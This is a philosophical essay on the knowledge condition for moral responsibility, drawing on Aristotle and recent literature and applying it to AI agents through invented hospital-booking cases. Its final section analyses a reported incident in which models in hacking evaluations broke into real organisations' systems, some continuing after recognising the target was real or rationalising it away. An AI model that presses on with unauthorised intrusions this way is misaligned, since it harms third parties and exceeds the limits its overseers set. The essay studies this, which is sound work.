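# The ignorance excuse and the knowledge requirement for moral responsibility, applied to machines

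## When not knowing excuses, and when it exempts

The epistemic condition on moral responsibility requires that a person know, believe or be aware of certain things before she can deserve praise or blame for what she did. In everyday life, people appeal to it by saying "I didn't know". If a host puts arsenic in her guests' tea because somebody has mixed it into her sugar, she does them terrible harm, but hardly anyone who knows the whole story will blame her. Philosophers have discussed this excuse since Aristotle, but for a long time they thought it was the easy part of the theory of responsibility and concentrated on free will. Over the past twenty years or so it has proved much harder than they thought, because it is not obvious what exactly a person must have failed to know, or how much the reason for her ignorance matters.

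When a software agent that makes and cancels bookings does harm because of an error in its data, it is natural to say that the system didn't know either. Whether that can clear the machine, as it clears the host, depends on which version of the knowledge requirement is right and on what sort of thing the machine is.

Most philosophers recognise two conditions on moral responsibility, each necessary and the two together sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition concerns freedom, or whether the agent had enough control over the act, and the epistemic condition concerns the agent's awareness. A man who is shoved through a shop window knows what is happening but cannot stop it, so he fails the control condition. If he instead leans on the window, unaware that the glazier has left it loose,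 he fails the epistemic condition. The distinction may not be sharp. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* initially treats the conditions separately, but reports that some theorists make awareness a part of control, arguing that a person who cannot see the moral significance of an act lacks the right sort of control over it.

Responsibility in this sense means being open to praise or blame, which takes more than causing something. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but that alone does not settle whether he is to blame. The same is true of machines, which plainly cause harm.

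### Excuse, justification, exemption

The subject depends on distinguishing whether an act was wrong from whether the agent is to blame for it. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, calls this the crucial distinction in the area. An excuse removes the blame but leaves the act wrong, whereas a justification is a reason why the act was not wrong, as when a driver breaks the speed limit to get a bleeding passenger to hospital.

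Ignorance can look like either a justification or an excuse. Suppose a doctor has three drugs. One will certainly help her patient a little. Of the other two, one would cure him and one would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. It seems that she ought to give the first drug, although it is certainly not the best of the three. This case, from Frank Jackson (1991), has persuaded many philosophers that what a person ought to do depends on her evidence. But if so, a person who does what her evidence supports has often done nothing wrong and needs no excuse. *Being Fully Excused* concludes that those who accept Jackson's lesson can no longer hold that ignorance excuses in the classical sense. Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017), in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, call ignorance that works this way a "crypto-justification". They reject the view that obligation depends on evidence, and anyone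 who wants ignorance to serve as an excuse needs to reject it in some such way.

The idea of exemption, as distinct from excuse, goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson began with feelings such as resentment and gratitude. You resent someone who hurts you out of contempt far more than someone who does you the same injury by accident, because you demand a certain regard from other people and only the contemptuous person has refused it. Someone who explains that the injury was an accident shows that he did not refuse it, but you can still demand regard from him and may well resent him later for something else. The demand itself is out of place with a small child, or with a person whose illness has for a time cut him off from ordinary relations with others. Strawson thought that we then take an "objective attitude" and see the other as someone "to be managed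 or handled or cured or trained". In the terms that Gary Watson later supplied and philosophers now use, the person who hurt you by accident has an excuse, and the small child is exempt.

Not knowing can figure in both excuses and exemptions, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose a two-year-old tips the host's arsenic into the teapot. Like the host, she does not know it is arsenic. If the host is told what is in the bowl and carries on, she is a poisoner, but telling the child makes no difference to whether she is to blame. The host is excused because she lacked a fact, whereas the child is exempt because she lacks the ability to do much with such facts, and her ignorance of this one plays no part in clearing her.

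By this test, ignorance can excuse an artificial system only if that same system would deserve blame in a case where it was not ignorant. If a thermostat with a broken sensor overheats a nursery, we might say it "didn't know" how hot the room was, but it would be no more open to blame with a working sensor, so the broken sensor is not an excuse. Anyone who pleads ignorance on behalf of a software agent therefore accepts that the agent could deserve blame, which is probably more than they meant to concede. On the view that no such system could deserve blame, the system is exempt, and if somebody has to answer for the harm, it will be a person who built, sold or deployed it.

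### John, Mary and the treadmill

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses one example to examine what an agent might need to be aware of to be morally responsible. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. He did it freely, and it was wrong because he had no good reason to do it, such as saving her from a bullet.

The obvious requirement is that he be aware of the act itself. If John takes the button for a light switch, or knows what it does but has no idea that Mary is on the belt, blame seems out of place. In both versions he knows that he is pressing a button. That description of his act is true and of no use; he has to be aware of it under a description that brings in the treadmill and Mary. There is a complication, since his ignorance may be his own fault. Perhaps a sign above the button warned him and he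 never looked. Most philosophers would then blame him after all, but derivatively, through the blame he bears for being ignorant. (Some have followed that thought back from one piece of ignorance to the next until hardly anybody turns out to be blameworthy for anything.)

John may also have to be aware of the moral significance of what he does. Such awareness can be *de dicto* or *de re*. He has *de dicto* awareness if he believes that pressing the button is wrong, all things considered. Thinking that there is something to be said against pressing it, though it is fine on balance, is not enough. He has *de re* awareness if he is aware of a feature that makes the act wrong, such as that it will hurt Mary, but has no view about whether the act is wrong. Alvarez and Littlejohn describe an employer, Ayn, who knows how much she demands of her workers and what it does to them, but does not see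 that it is wrong to demand so much. She has *de re* awareness but not *de dicto* awareness.

Ayn's case is one of moral rather than factual ignorance. *Excuse without Exculpation* (Sliwa 2020) illustrates the difference with a poisoned cake. I might give you a slice because I don't know it is poisoned, or I might know about the poison and think it permissible to give you the slice anyway. Everyone agrees that the first kind of mistake can excuse, but whether the second ever does is the most disputed question in the literature.

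For John to be to blame for the broken arm, and not just for pressing the button, he must presumably have had some inkling that harm would follow. Philosophers disagree about how specific that belief must be. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief about the very kind of event that occurred, here a broken arm, while John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only the belief that someone might get hurt. Many writers don't require actual foresight at all, only that the agent could reasonably have foreseen the result. The difference between these two requirements is large for a system that nobody designed to predict the results of its actions.

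The last candidate is awareness of alternatives. Neil Levy holds that a person deserves blame only if she believed that she could have done something else and understood why it mattered. Carolina Sartorio disagrees. Her argument starts from cases in which a hidden meddler would have forced the agent to act if she had hesitated, but the agent acts on her own. Sartorio argues that the agent can be blameworthy even if she knows that she has no alternative, provided that this knowledge plays no part in her deliberation.

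### Beliefs in use and beliefs in store

A belief may be *occurrent*, meaning consciously in mind, or *dispositional*, meaning held and ready to come to mind when something calls for it. Ishtiyaque Haji's example is Tara, who believes that getting drunk is wrong but drinks her third gin and tonic without that belief coming to mind. Is she aware that she is doing wrong?

Levy, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports him, once gave a reason to think that blame requires occurrent belief, meaning a belief the person is consciously thinking about at the time. We can fairly expect people to do only what they can reach by explicit reasoning, and nobody reasons explicitly from a thought she is not having. But a babysitter who knows about an infant's allergy, forgets it, and feeds him the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she wasn't thinking about the allergy. Critics add that if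 only conscious thoughts counted, people could escape blame by taking care not to think. However, someone who does that has usually done it knowingly, and can be blamed for that. The babysitter didn't deliberately avoid thinking about the allergy, so her case is harder to explain for those who insist on occurrent belief.

### Why belief and not knowledge

The epistemic condition is also called the "knowledge condition", but most recent writers avoid the word "knowledge" because of a case Rosen described in 2008. Dorfman wants to poison his wife. He buys what he believes is arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, and puts it in her tea. This time it is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman's belief was true, but he was not justified in trusting the chemist, so he did not know that it was arsenic. He is just as blameworthy as if he had known. Whatever blame requires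 must therefore be something Dorfman had, which rules out knowledge.

The natural conclusion is that true belief is enough. Some philosophers, including Carl Ginet, also require the belief to be reasonable or justified. This has an odd result: Dorfman meets the condition only if it was reasonable to trust that chemist, so his gullibility could excuse him. Others drop the truth requirement as well. For Haji, Zimmerman and Levy, what matters is whether a person believes she is doing wrong. On their view, someone who defies what she believes morality requires is open to blame even if she is mistaken about morality and the act was harmless or right.

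If awareness is true belief, ignorance is the lack of true belief, and most writers on the excuse now define it that way. In *When ignorance excuses* (2019), Pierre Le Morvan defends the older view that ignorance is lack of knowledge. This requires him to give up the familiar principle that a person who acts from factual ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance. He can then call Dorfman ignorant and still blame him in full, so the two camps need not disagree about Dorfman.

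### Kinds of ignorance, and two bars of chocolate

Not every way of lacking a true belief excuses equally well. Rik Peels, who has done more than anyone to sort them, distinguished four in 2014, and Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, state them precisely. Take some proposition that is in fact true, such as "this chocolate contains poison". A person may be ignorant of it in these ways:

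- *disbelieving ignorance*: she believes that it is false;
- *suspending ignorance*: she suspends judgment on it;
- *deep ignorance*: she neither believes it, nor disbelieves it, nor suspends judgment, typically because it has never crossed her mind;
- *warrantless ignorance*: she believes it, and it is true, but she does not know it. This is Dorfman's state.

Peels argues that only disbelieving and deep ignorance can excuse fully. On his definition, a person is fully excused when she fails to meet an obligation but, because of her ignorance, bears no blame for the outcome. A full excuse differs from a justification because the obligation still stands.

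His two examples show the difference. In the first, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. He had no reason to suspect this, so he is not to blame at all. In the second, he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate bars in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is open. Because the family often leaves open bars in the desk, he gives it to her anyway, and it is poisoned. He has acted recklessly, but he is less to blame than if he had known, so he has a partial excuse.

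The father's innocence depends on more than his state of mind. Peels stipulates that he had no indication of the danger. A father who sat through the news bulletin thinking about football might be just as deeply ignorant but much less innocent. A full excuse seems to require both that the ignorance is of the right kind and that it came about in the right way.

The idea of a partial excuse is less settled than the example suggests. Sliwa shows how many philosophers treat an excuse as something that removes blame entirely; R. Jay Wallace calls excuses "blameworthiness inhibitors". She thinks excuses vary in strength, as a migraine is a better excuse for missing a friend's party than a slight headache. She reserves the word "partial" for cases where someone has an excuse for one of the wrongs in an act but not for another. On her account, the reckless father has a weak excuse.

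What a person is ignorant of also matters. Peels lists the obligation itself, her ability to meet it, how to meet it, and the fact that failing to act will cause the harm. Two of these add to John's list. A friend who sees Mary on the moving belt may know that he ought to stop it but not know that the red cord beside him would do so.

Peels has since refined the scheme. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2023 book *Ignorance* distinguishes six kinds and no longer counts warrantless ignorance as ignorance. One of the new kinds is *complete* ignorance, in which a person has not considered a matter because she lacks the concepts or abilities to consider it. This kind matters most for machines. A system without the concept of harm is completely ignorant that its act is harmful, and telling it so would not help, because it could not understand the information. If a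 system lacks the concepts or abilities to consider anything that morality is about, it is exempt from responsibility rather than excused.

### Three cases

The theories can be compared using three invented cases about an AI agent that books and cancels transport for a hospital's patients. In each case, the agent is assumed to know, judge and accept things. Whether any machine does so in the sense that blame requires is a separate dispute.

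In case A, the agent cancels a patient's ride because a record wrongly lists him as discharged, and he misses his dialysis. This is a plain case of factual ignorance, of the disbelieving kind, since the agent takes him to have gone home and not to need the ride. If the agent were a human clerk, the only question would be whether she ought to have checked. With a machine, we must first ask whether it has an excuse at all, or whether, like the thermostat, it could not be blamed even if the record were correct.

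In Case B, the same agent makes no factual mistake and cancels the ride knowing that the patient will miss dialysis. It learned from old records to give patients like him little weight, and it does not class the cancellation as wrong. Like Ayn's, its awareness is *de re* and not *de dicto*. Theories disagree about this case because some hold that blame requires a belief that the act is wrong, while others hold that awareness of what makes it wrong is enough. The case also raises the question of whether it matters where the agent's weighting came from, since the agent did not choose the records it learned from.

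In case C the agent has a false belief about wrongness. It accepts a rule that telling a patient about a cancelled ride is wrong, and it judges that warning this patient would break the rule. It warns him anyway, because he would otherwise come to harm. The act is right but goes against the agent's own moral judgment. Case C tests whether an agent can deserve praise, which the literature discusses much less than blame, for a right act that it thinks is wrong. The case also challenges the view of Haji, Zimmerman and Levy that believing one is doing wrong can be enough for blame, even if the act is not wrong.

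## Aristotle on acting from ignorance and acting in ignorance

Modern philosophers usually trace both conditions on moral responsibility, control and awareness, to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The main discussion is in chapters 1 and 5 of Book III, and chapter 8 of Book V, on injustice, adds some important lines. Scholars cite the work by the page, column and line of Immanuel Bekker's Greek edition, so 1110b18 is line 18 in the second column of page 1110.

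Aristotle starts from the fact that people praise and blame voluntary acts, and pardon or sometimes pity involuntary ones (1109b30–35). An act can be involuntary because of force or ignorance. An act is forced when it starts outside the person and he contributes nothing to it, as when the wind carries him off. Acts under pressure are mixed, but Aristotle puts them nearer to the voluntary. Nobody would choose in the abstract to throw his cargo overboard, but a sensible person would do so in a storm (1110a8–19).

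Aristotle counts an act as voluntary when it starts in the agent and the agent is aware of its particular circumstances (1111a22–24). This standard is low enough to include animals and children, and Aristotle thinks it so obvious that they act voluntarily that he uses this as a premise (1111a25–26).

### Involuntary, or merely not voluntary

Suppose two people each give a sick relative a drink to save him, and the drink kills him. Neither knew that it would. One is horrified, but the other, who was due to inherit, doesn't much mind. Aristotle says that nothing done because of ignorance is voluntary, but that only the person who feels pain and regret has acted involuntarily. The heir's act is merely "not voluntary", and Aristotle thinks the heir "should have a name of his own" (1110b18–24). English writers now call such acts non-voluntary.

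This is puzzling, because the regret comes after the act and cannot change what was done. We can sensibly read the regret as evidence of whether the act went against what the agent wanted. The horrified relative would have held back if he had known, and the heir might not have. But Aristotle requires more than evidence, since he repeats at 1111a19–21 that the act must cause the agent pain and regret.

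It is also not clear what the heir loses by feeling no regret. *Blame It on the AI?* (Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues, 2022), which applies Aristotle to machines, says that regret is needed to absolve the agent of responsibility. That goes further than Aristotle's argument. Aristotle blames people for voluntary acts, and the heir's act was not voluntary, so he should escape blame for the death. He loses the pardon and pity that Aristotle reserves for involuntary acts. People may well think badly of him for not minding, but that is a judgment on his character rather than blame for the death.

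A system that cannot feel regret raises the same question. A language model will apologize as soon as somebody points out its error, but Aristotle requires pain, and such a ready apology is poor evidence of it. The booking agent in case A may never apologize, since its session could end long before a nurse finds out that the patient has missed his dialysis. If regret means felt pain, a system that feels nothing can never act involuntarily. All its innocent errors are non-voluntary, like the heir's, though it isn't callous as he is.

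If regret matters only as evidence of what the agent would have done had it known the facts, the machine has a stronger claim to the excuse. The agent in case A would have kept the ride if the record had been correct. Its developers can check this by running it again with the corrected record, which nobody can do with a grieving relative. The cancellation was therefore contrary to the agent's aims, whether or not the agent feels anything, and there is a reasonable case for calling the cancellation involuntary.

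Either way the act is not voluntary, and the choice between the two words matters only for pardon.

### What a person may fail to know

Aristotle lists six particulars of an act that a person might get wrong (1111a3–15). The table shows them alongside his examples and case A.

| The particular | Aristotle's example | The booking agent in case A |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting | Nobody could be ignorant of this unless he were out of his mind | No mistake |
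| What he is doing | Someone gives away a secret, not knowing that it was one | It knows that it is cancelling a booking, but not that it is stopping a treatment |
| Whom or what he is acting on | Merope, in a lost play by Euripides, takes her son for an enemy | It takes the patient for a man who has gone home |
| What he is doing it with | A man thinks that a sharp spear has a button on its point | No mistake |
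| What the act leads to | Someone gives a drink to save a life, and it kills | It expects to save a wasted journey |
| How he is doing it | Someone sparring means to give a light tap and does real injury | No mistake |

The agent is wrong about three of the six particulars. It is ignorant of both the circumstances of the act and its end, which Aristotle considers the most important particulars. He adds that the case is strongest when a person is ignorant of these (1111a15–19).

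As for the first row, Aristotle thinks it absurd that a sane person could fail to know who he is, since he would have to be unaware that he is himself. This is not absurd for software. An agent may run in many copies at once or act through an employee's account, and its only evidence about its own identity may be a few lines of incorrect instructions written by somebody else. Machines may therefore have a kind of factual ignorance that Aristotle saw no need to excuse.

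The list does not settle whether the ignorance was the agent's own fault. Aristotle takes this up in V.8, where he grades the harms people do one another (1135b11–25). If the harm was contrary to reasonable expectation, it is a misadventure. If the person could have expected it but acted without vice, it is a mistake, and the fault starts in him. Harm done knowingly but without deliberation is an act of injustice, though it does not make the person unjust. Harm done "of set purpose", in F. H. Peters's translation of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, shows that he is unjust.

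On this scale, case A is a misadventure if a ward clerk ticked the wrong box and the agent had nothing else to go on. If the agent's own list of bookings showed that the man was still being treated, it could have expected the harm, and a clerk in its place would have made a mistake. But a person is careless only if they had the power to take care (1114a1–3), so an agent whose developers gave it no way to ask the ward did not neglect to ask.

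### The drunk man and the trained machine

A drunk man who hits his friend may not know what he is doing, but Aristotle holds that he acts because of drink and *in* ignorance, not because of ignorance. He says the same of a man in a rage (1110b24–27). The difference lies in what explains the harm. A man who mistakenly thinks the point of his spear is covered will put it down if he is told that it is bare. Telling the drunk man that he is hitting his friend may do no good, because the drink explains both the blow and his failure to take things in.

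In III.5 Aristotle gives another reason for not letting the drunk man off. Lawgivers punish people for ignorance itself when those people are responsible for it. They also double the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender had the power not to get drunk and getting drunk caused his ignorance (1113b30–33). A note to another translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics* traces the double penalty to Pittacus, who ruled Mytilene.

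These two reasons usually go together, but not always. A man whose drink was spiked acts in ignorance and because of drink, as the ordinary drunk does, but he never had the power to stay sober, so by the reasoning of III.5 nobody should punish him. Aristotle says something similar about anger in V.8, where he says the trouble starts with the person who provoked the angry man (1135b25–27).

Aristotle ends V.8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* by saying that mistakes made from ignorance are excusable, but mistakes made in ignorance because of a passion "neither natural nor such as man is liable to" are not (1136a5–9, trans. W. D. Ross). This seems to leave open the possibility that mistakes made in ignorance because of a natural passion are excusable. It also fits awkwardly with III.1, where he begins by saying that people pardon involuntary acts. In V.8 he counts some acts as involuntary and refuses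 to pardon them. It is hard to read "involuntary" in quite the same sense in both books.

Training may leave a machine in a state that resembles drunkenness in one respect. Suppose developers rewarded a booking agent so heavily for cutting wasted journeys that it ignores signs that a patient still needs his ride. Its ignorance on a given day then results from its training, and giving it more information may not help. The state its training produced explains both its ignorance and its act, as drunkenness explains both in the drunk man.

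The comparison fails on the point that matters in III.5, because the drunk man had the power not to drink, while a system has no power to refuse its training. Before the training, there is no agent to refuse it. A closer comparison is a man whose drink somebody spiked, or a man blind from birth. Aristotle says nobody would reproach a man born blind, but everyone would blame a man who had gone blind through drink (1114a25–28). If a model's blind spots come from its training, they are like blindness from birth for the model. The developers had the power to take care.

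This could change with systems that keep shaping themselves after release. Suppose the booking agent can write notes for its own later sessions and, to save time, writes that discharge records never need checking with the ward. A month later, it cancels a ride relying on that note. Its ignorance now results from something it did when it could have done otherwise. If it was ever an agent that people can blame, it is now in much the same position as the drunk man.

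### Ignorance of what one ought to do

Aristotle treats ignorance of right and wrong differently from ignorance of facts. He says that every wicked person is ignorant of what he should and should not do, and that this kind of error makes people unjust (1110b28–30). So such ignorance cannot make an act involuntary. He calls it ignorance of the universal, as opposed to the particulars, and says that people blame those who have it (1110b32–33). If having the wrong aims were an excuse, a person with worse aims would have a better excuse.

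The agent in case B knows that the patient will miss dialysis and is right about all the particulars. Nothing in III.1 makes the cancellation involuntary, and a human clerk who reasoned the same way would be to blame.

Most commentators think Aristotle allows no exceptions to this. In the master's thesis *Moral Ignorance and Blameworthiness in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, O'Hagan (2016) calls this "the common view" and attributes it to more than a dozen commentators, from Thomas Aquinas to Terence Irwin and Susan Sauvé Meyer. Several find it harsh and look for ways to soften it. J. O. Urmson suggests that Aristotle was thinking only of extreme vice and of people who act against their own judgment. Gerard Hughes thinks he had in mind the Athenian courts, where such ignorance was no defence. Ross thinks Aristotle simply assumes that anyone who doesn't know right from wrong is to blame for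 not knowing.

O'Hagan argues that Aristotle never committed himself to the view. He imagines someone who grew up without guidance in a corrupt society and then enters a better one, where he acts badly without knowing any better. His acts are voluntary, but it would be strange to blame him as much as a well-brought-up man who had grown careless. On O'Hagan's reading, some voluntary acts deserve neither praise nor blame.

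He has some support in III.5. Aristotle says that lawgivers punish people for ignorance of laws that they ought to know and that are "not difficult" (1113b33–1114a1), which suggests that lawgivers may forgive ignorance of difficult ones. A few lines earlier, he exempts from punishment people who aren't responsible for their ignorance, and he doesn't limit this to ignorance of particulars (1113b23–25). These passages are not enough to overturn such an old consensus, since Aristotle says flatly in III.1 that ignorance of the universal earns blame. But they show that the harsh reading needs an extra premise, that such ignorance is always the person's own fault.

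In much of III.5, Aristotle defends something like that premise. He argues that people become unjust by cheating and intemperate by spending their time drinking, and that only a senseless person could fail to realise that repeated acts produce a settled character (1114a4–10). Once formed, the character may be as hard to undo as a dropped stone is to call back, but letting go of the stone was up to the person (1114a17–19). Aristotle then considers the objection that everyone pursues what appears good to him, and perhaps nobody controls what appears good to him (1114a31–b1). He replies that if each person is somehow responsible for his character, he is also somehow responsible for how things appear to him. He seems to want only a modest version of this, since he later says that people are "somehow partly responsible" for their character (1114b22–24). They control their acts from beginning to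 end, but only the beginning of their dispositions (1114b30–1115a3).

A machine's training partly resembles this. In reinforcement learning, a system acts repeatedly and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward, so its dispositions grow out of its own acts. But the developers choose the tasks and rewards, and the machine does not control even the beginning, because nothing in it at that point knows that such acts will produce such a character and could decide against them.

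What this means for case B depends on why Aristotle thinks that character matters. If Ross is right, blame for moral ignorance rests on the person's own fault in becoming ignorant, and since the booking agent had no part in choosing the records it learned from, there is no ground for blaming it. Meyer, in *Aristotle on Moral Responsibility* (second edition 2011), takes a different view of the theory as a whole. She argues that voluntary acts matter to Aristotle because the agent's character produces them, and that he does not make responsibility for acts depend on responsibility for character. If so, a bad history is no defence, and the question about case B is whether the agent's weighting of patients amounts to a character. (Modern philosophers have their own versions of the thought that vice can ground blame, and they still dispute whether moral ignorance excuses.)

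Aristotle points out that if nature fixes what appears good to each person, virtue is no more voluntary than vice (1114b12–16). Likewise, anyone who excuses the agent for giving little weight to patients like this one, because its training fixed its aims, must also deny praise to an agent whose training taught it to care for them.

Aristotle also argues that even if nature sets a person's goal, what the person does to pursue it may still be up to them, and that would be enough to make virtue and vice voluntary (1114b16–21). This could apply to a machine that has fixed aims but real freedom in how it pursues them.

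### The Moral Responsibility Test

Constantinescu and colleagues turn these chapters into a set of conditions for deciding whether any entity, human or artificial, is morally responsible. It must:

1. cause the outcome through an action or omission that it initiated and controlled (causation);
2. act without physical or psychological coercion, on its own will and intention (freedom);
3. know the relevant details of the context (knowledge);
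4. be able to evaluate the moral significance of what it does in relation to a purpose (deliberation).

Causation, freedom and knowledge come from Aristotle's account of voluntary action, and deliberation comes from his account of deliberate choice, which he says children and animals are incapable of. The paper notes that Sarah Broadie takes only voluntariness to be necessary for responsibility, but it cites Irwin and Meyer in support of adding deliberation. The order of the conditions matters because something must be an agent to be a moral agent. Causation and freedom make it an agent, and knowledge and deliberation make it a moral agent. The paper presents the conditions as the Moral Responsibility Test, a short program of nested yes-or-no questions.

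They apply the test to an "artificial moral advisor", an imagined app that learns its user's values and recommends what to do. In an example they adapt from Robert Sparrow, Adam's father Zack is in a coma. If the doctors do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he may live another ten years in poor condition. Adam asks the app what to do and follows its recommendation.

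They argue that the app fails every condition. It does not cause the outcome, because Adam set the purpose and gave the instruction. It isn't free, because its training data and Adam's stated preferences limit what it can recommend. They compare it to a voter threatened with death, rather than one who has only read a newspaper article praising a candidate. It lacks knowledge, because it depends on what Adam tells it and has no personal history to help it ask the right questions about Zack. It cannot deliberate, because that takes practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought people acquire only through experience of particular situations. They conclude that Adam is fully responsible, and they expect the same result for autonomous artificial moral agents in general, given the current state of deep learning and its likely development in the near future.

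This last step puts them at odds with Christian List, who argued in 2021 that AI systems that need little or no human input while in use are "new loci of agency". They report him as adding that evolutionary computing could even remove humans from responsibility completely. They reply in a footnote that the four conditions give them strong reasons for scepticism even about such systems.

The footnote is too hasty. The argument about causation works because Adam stands between the advice and the outcome. Nobody stands between the booking agent in case A and the outcome, because the agent cancels the ride itself. The remaining point is that people set the agent's purpose, but employers also set purposes for their staff, and a clerk who cancels a ride still does the cancelling.

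A worse problem for their argument about freedom is that Aristotle considered something like it and rejected it. He says that if pleasant and noble things forced us to act because they work on us from outside, all acts would be forced, since everyone acts for the sake of such things (1110b9–11). Training is more like an upbringing than a threat, because it produces the machine's choices, whereas a threat sets a person against what he would otherwise choose. A better argument from Aristotle would be that the machine had no part in its own upbringing, but that argument belongs to III.5 and does not concern coercion.

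A machine advisor typically no longer has to rely on what its user tells it. An agent connected to a hospital's booking system may have more information about the patient's appointments than any clerk. The argument from personal history is stronger because it concerns how a system could interpret the facts, not how many it has.

Another difficulty is that the test, at least in the minimal form in which they encode it, includes a question about whether the entity knows the relevant details but none about why it might not. The drunk man would answer no and be classified as not a responsible agent, although they acknowledge in a note that his ignorance is culpable. An innocent driver who had been given the wrong address would get the same verdict as a thermostat. They do allow that someone who is generally a moral agent may fall short on a particular occasion and bear less responsibility for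 it, but the program treats an excuse and an exemption alike.

### Do machines lack moral perception?

Yang concedes much more to machines in *Against Moral Deference* (2026), a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal. Yang holds that sufficiently advanced artificial moral agents could meet the control condition, because they could deliberate flexibly about means and practical ends, but would still fail the epistemic condition. That condition requires awareness of the morally salient particulars, which on Yang's account comes through moral perception, and such agents lack it.

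Aristotle thinks that good judgment depends on a kind of perception. For example, an experienced nurse notices that a patient is frightened and sees at once that this matters, without deriving it from a rule. *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI* (Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to object to programming machines with ready-made principles. It argues that what people consider right in a dilemma varies with culture and circumstance, and that a system that cannot evaluate the context is bound to fail.

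But a person needs no moral sensitivity to know the particulars in III.1, such as whether a spear has a button on its point. Whether a patient has gone home is the same kind of fact, and only ignorance of such facts wins pardon. Moral perception is needed to see which facts count. It is part of practical wisdom, which Aristotle doesn't require of everyone he blames. People blame the wicked man, for example, even though he is ignorant of what he should do. If a lack of moral perception were enough to exempt someone from blame, it would exempt most of the people Aristotle wants to hold blameworthy.

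A defender of Yang could reply that the wicked man had the capacity and let it go to ruin, whereas a machine never had it. If true, that would be a good exemption. Whether it is true isn't obvious from Aristotle. It depends on whether a system can only sort facts under labels that people have given it, or can pick out the decisive fact for itself in a new situation.

### The spear without a button

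In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a relevant case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic found that this had happened in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment.

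Anthropic says the models mistook the real systems they came upon for parts of the exercise. It adds that a target's realistic appearance would not by itself have shown them that it was real, because such exercises often include realistic details. The evidence for what the models believed is mainly the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. That evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, since false beliefs make the affair look more like a fault in the set-up than in the models. Anthropic says it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and that METR would have access to all the transcripts.

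The obvious comparison is Aristotle's man who thrusts with a spear in practice, believing that its point is covered by a button when it is bare. The models also thought that they were practising, but their mistake was about what they were acting on, not about their instrument. In Aristotle's list they therefore belong beside Merope, who took her son for an enemy. The people who set up the exercise had told them that it was practice, as if the trainer had handed the man the spear and assured him that the button was on. As long as the models had no sign to the contrary, their ignorance was of a particular circumstance and had its origin outside them, and a human contestant in that position would have an excellent excuse.

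The three incidents differ in what happened once there were signs, and Aristotle's distinctions separate them quite well.

The first involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. In all four the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. If it believed that the company had agreed to take part, it was still mistaken about a particular, like a man who sees that the point is bare but thinks his opponent is wearing armour. If it thought that an exercise entitles a contestant to attack a company that has agreed to nothing, it was mistaken about what one ought to do, which Aristotle does not pardon. It is unclear from Anthropic's account which mistake the model made. In one place Anthropic mentions the rationalisation in two runs only, and in another it says generally that the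 models which carried on did so because they assumed that the real system was part of the challenge.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned early in the run that if this was the real internet, the step it was considering would be a real attack and was "NOT okay". It then wrongly persuaded itself that the environment was staged, partly because the system's calendar showed a date in 2026. It never went back to the question, even when there was more evidence. This is like a man who feels that a spear is sharp and then persuades himself that it has a button on it. Aristotle would ask whether the ignorance came from carelessness and whether it was in the agent's power to take more care (1114a1–3). A human would have little defence here. Anthropic thinks that a human participant who had gone to the same lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just an evaluation.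 It also thinks that the model's actions fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed.

An internal research model caused the third incident. For most of the run it treated the real machines as simulated. Later it noticed that the machine it had broken into had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped without being told to, though later than Anthropic would have liked. There is no mention of regret in the account. But if regret matters as evidence that the act went against what the agent wanted, stopping on discovery is evidence of the same kind, and this incident comes closest to Aristotle's involuntary act.

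Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with the models improving in this respect, but that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. It would therefore be rash to conclude that the models are improving. The third model's behaviour also does not prove that Mythos 5 had the power to do the same.

The incidents count against the strongest form of the argument from moral perception. Two of the models identified, without help, the one particular on which the rightness of their acts depended, namely whether the target was real. Mythos 5 is also the best evidence on the other side, since it recognised what mattered and then gave more weight to a bad argument about the date. A sceptic can say that both models were only producing reasoning that their training made likely. That is an objection to crediting them with any awareness, moral or factual, and it would apply equally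 to their mistake.

If the sceptic is right, the models are exempt, and the relevant ignorance is that of the people involved. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines could reach the internet. This too was ignorance of a particular, and under the rule in III.5 it excuses them only if they took the care that was in their power. Anthropic itself names precautions that would have revealed the error sooner, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them.

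## Whether a machine can be aware of what it is doing

Anyone who denies that machines have any awareness needs to explain what is missing. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, went through the standard conditions on responsibility, looking for one that a machine could not meet even in principle. They found only one serious candidate, awareness of an act as one's own, and left open whether a machine could have it.

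They favour an account on which an agent controls an act if it can detect and respond to what matters morally in its situation. People can tell that a swimmer is drowning from his shouting and waving, which a machine can detect too. If the machine still lacks something, they think, it is awareness of these facts as reasons to act.

### Belief without feeling

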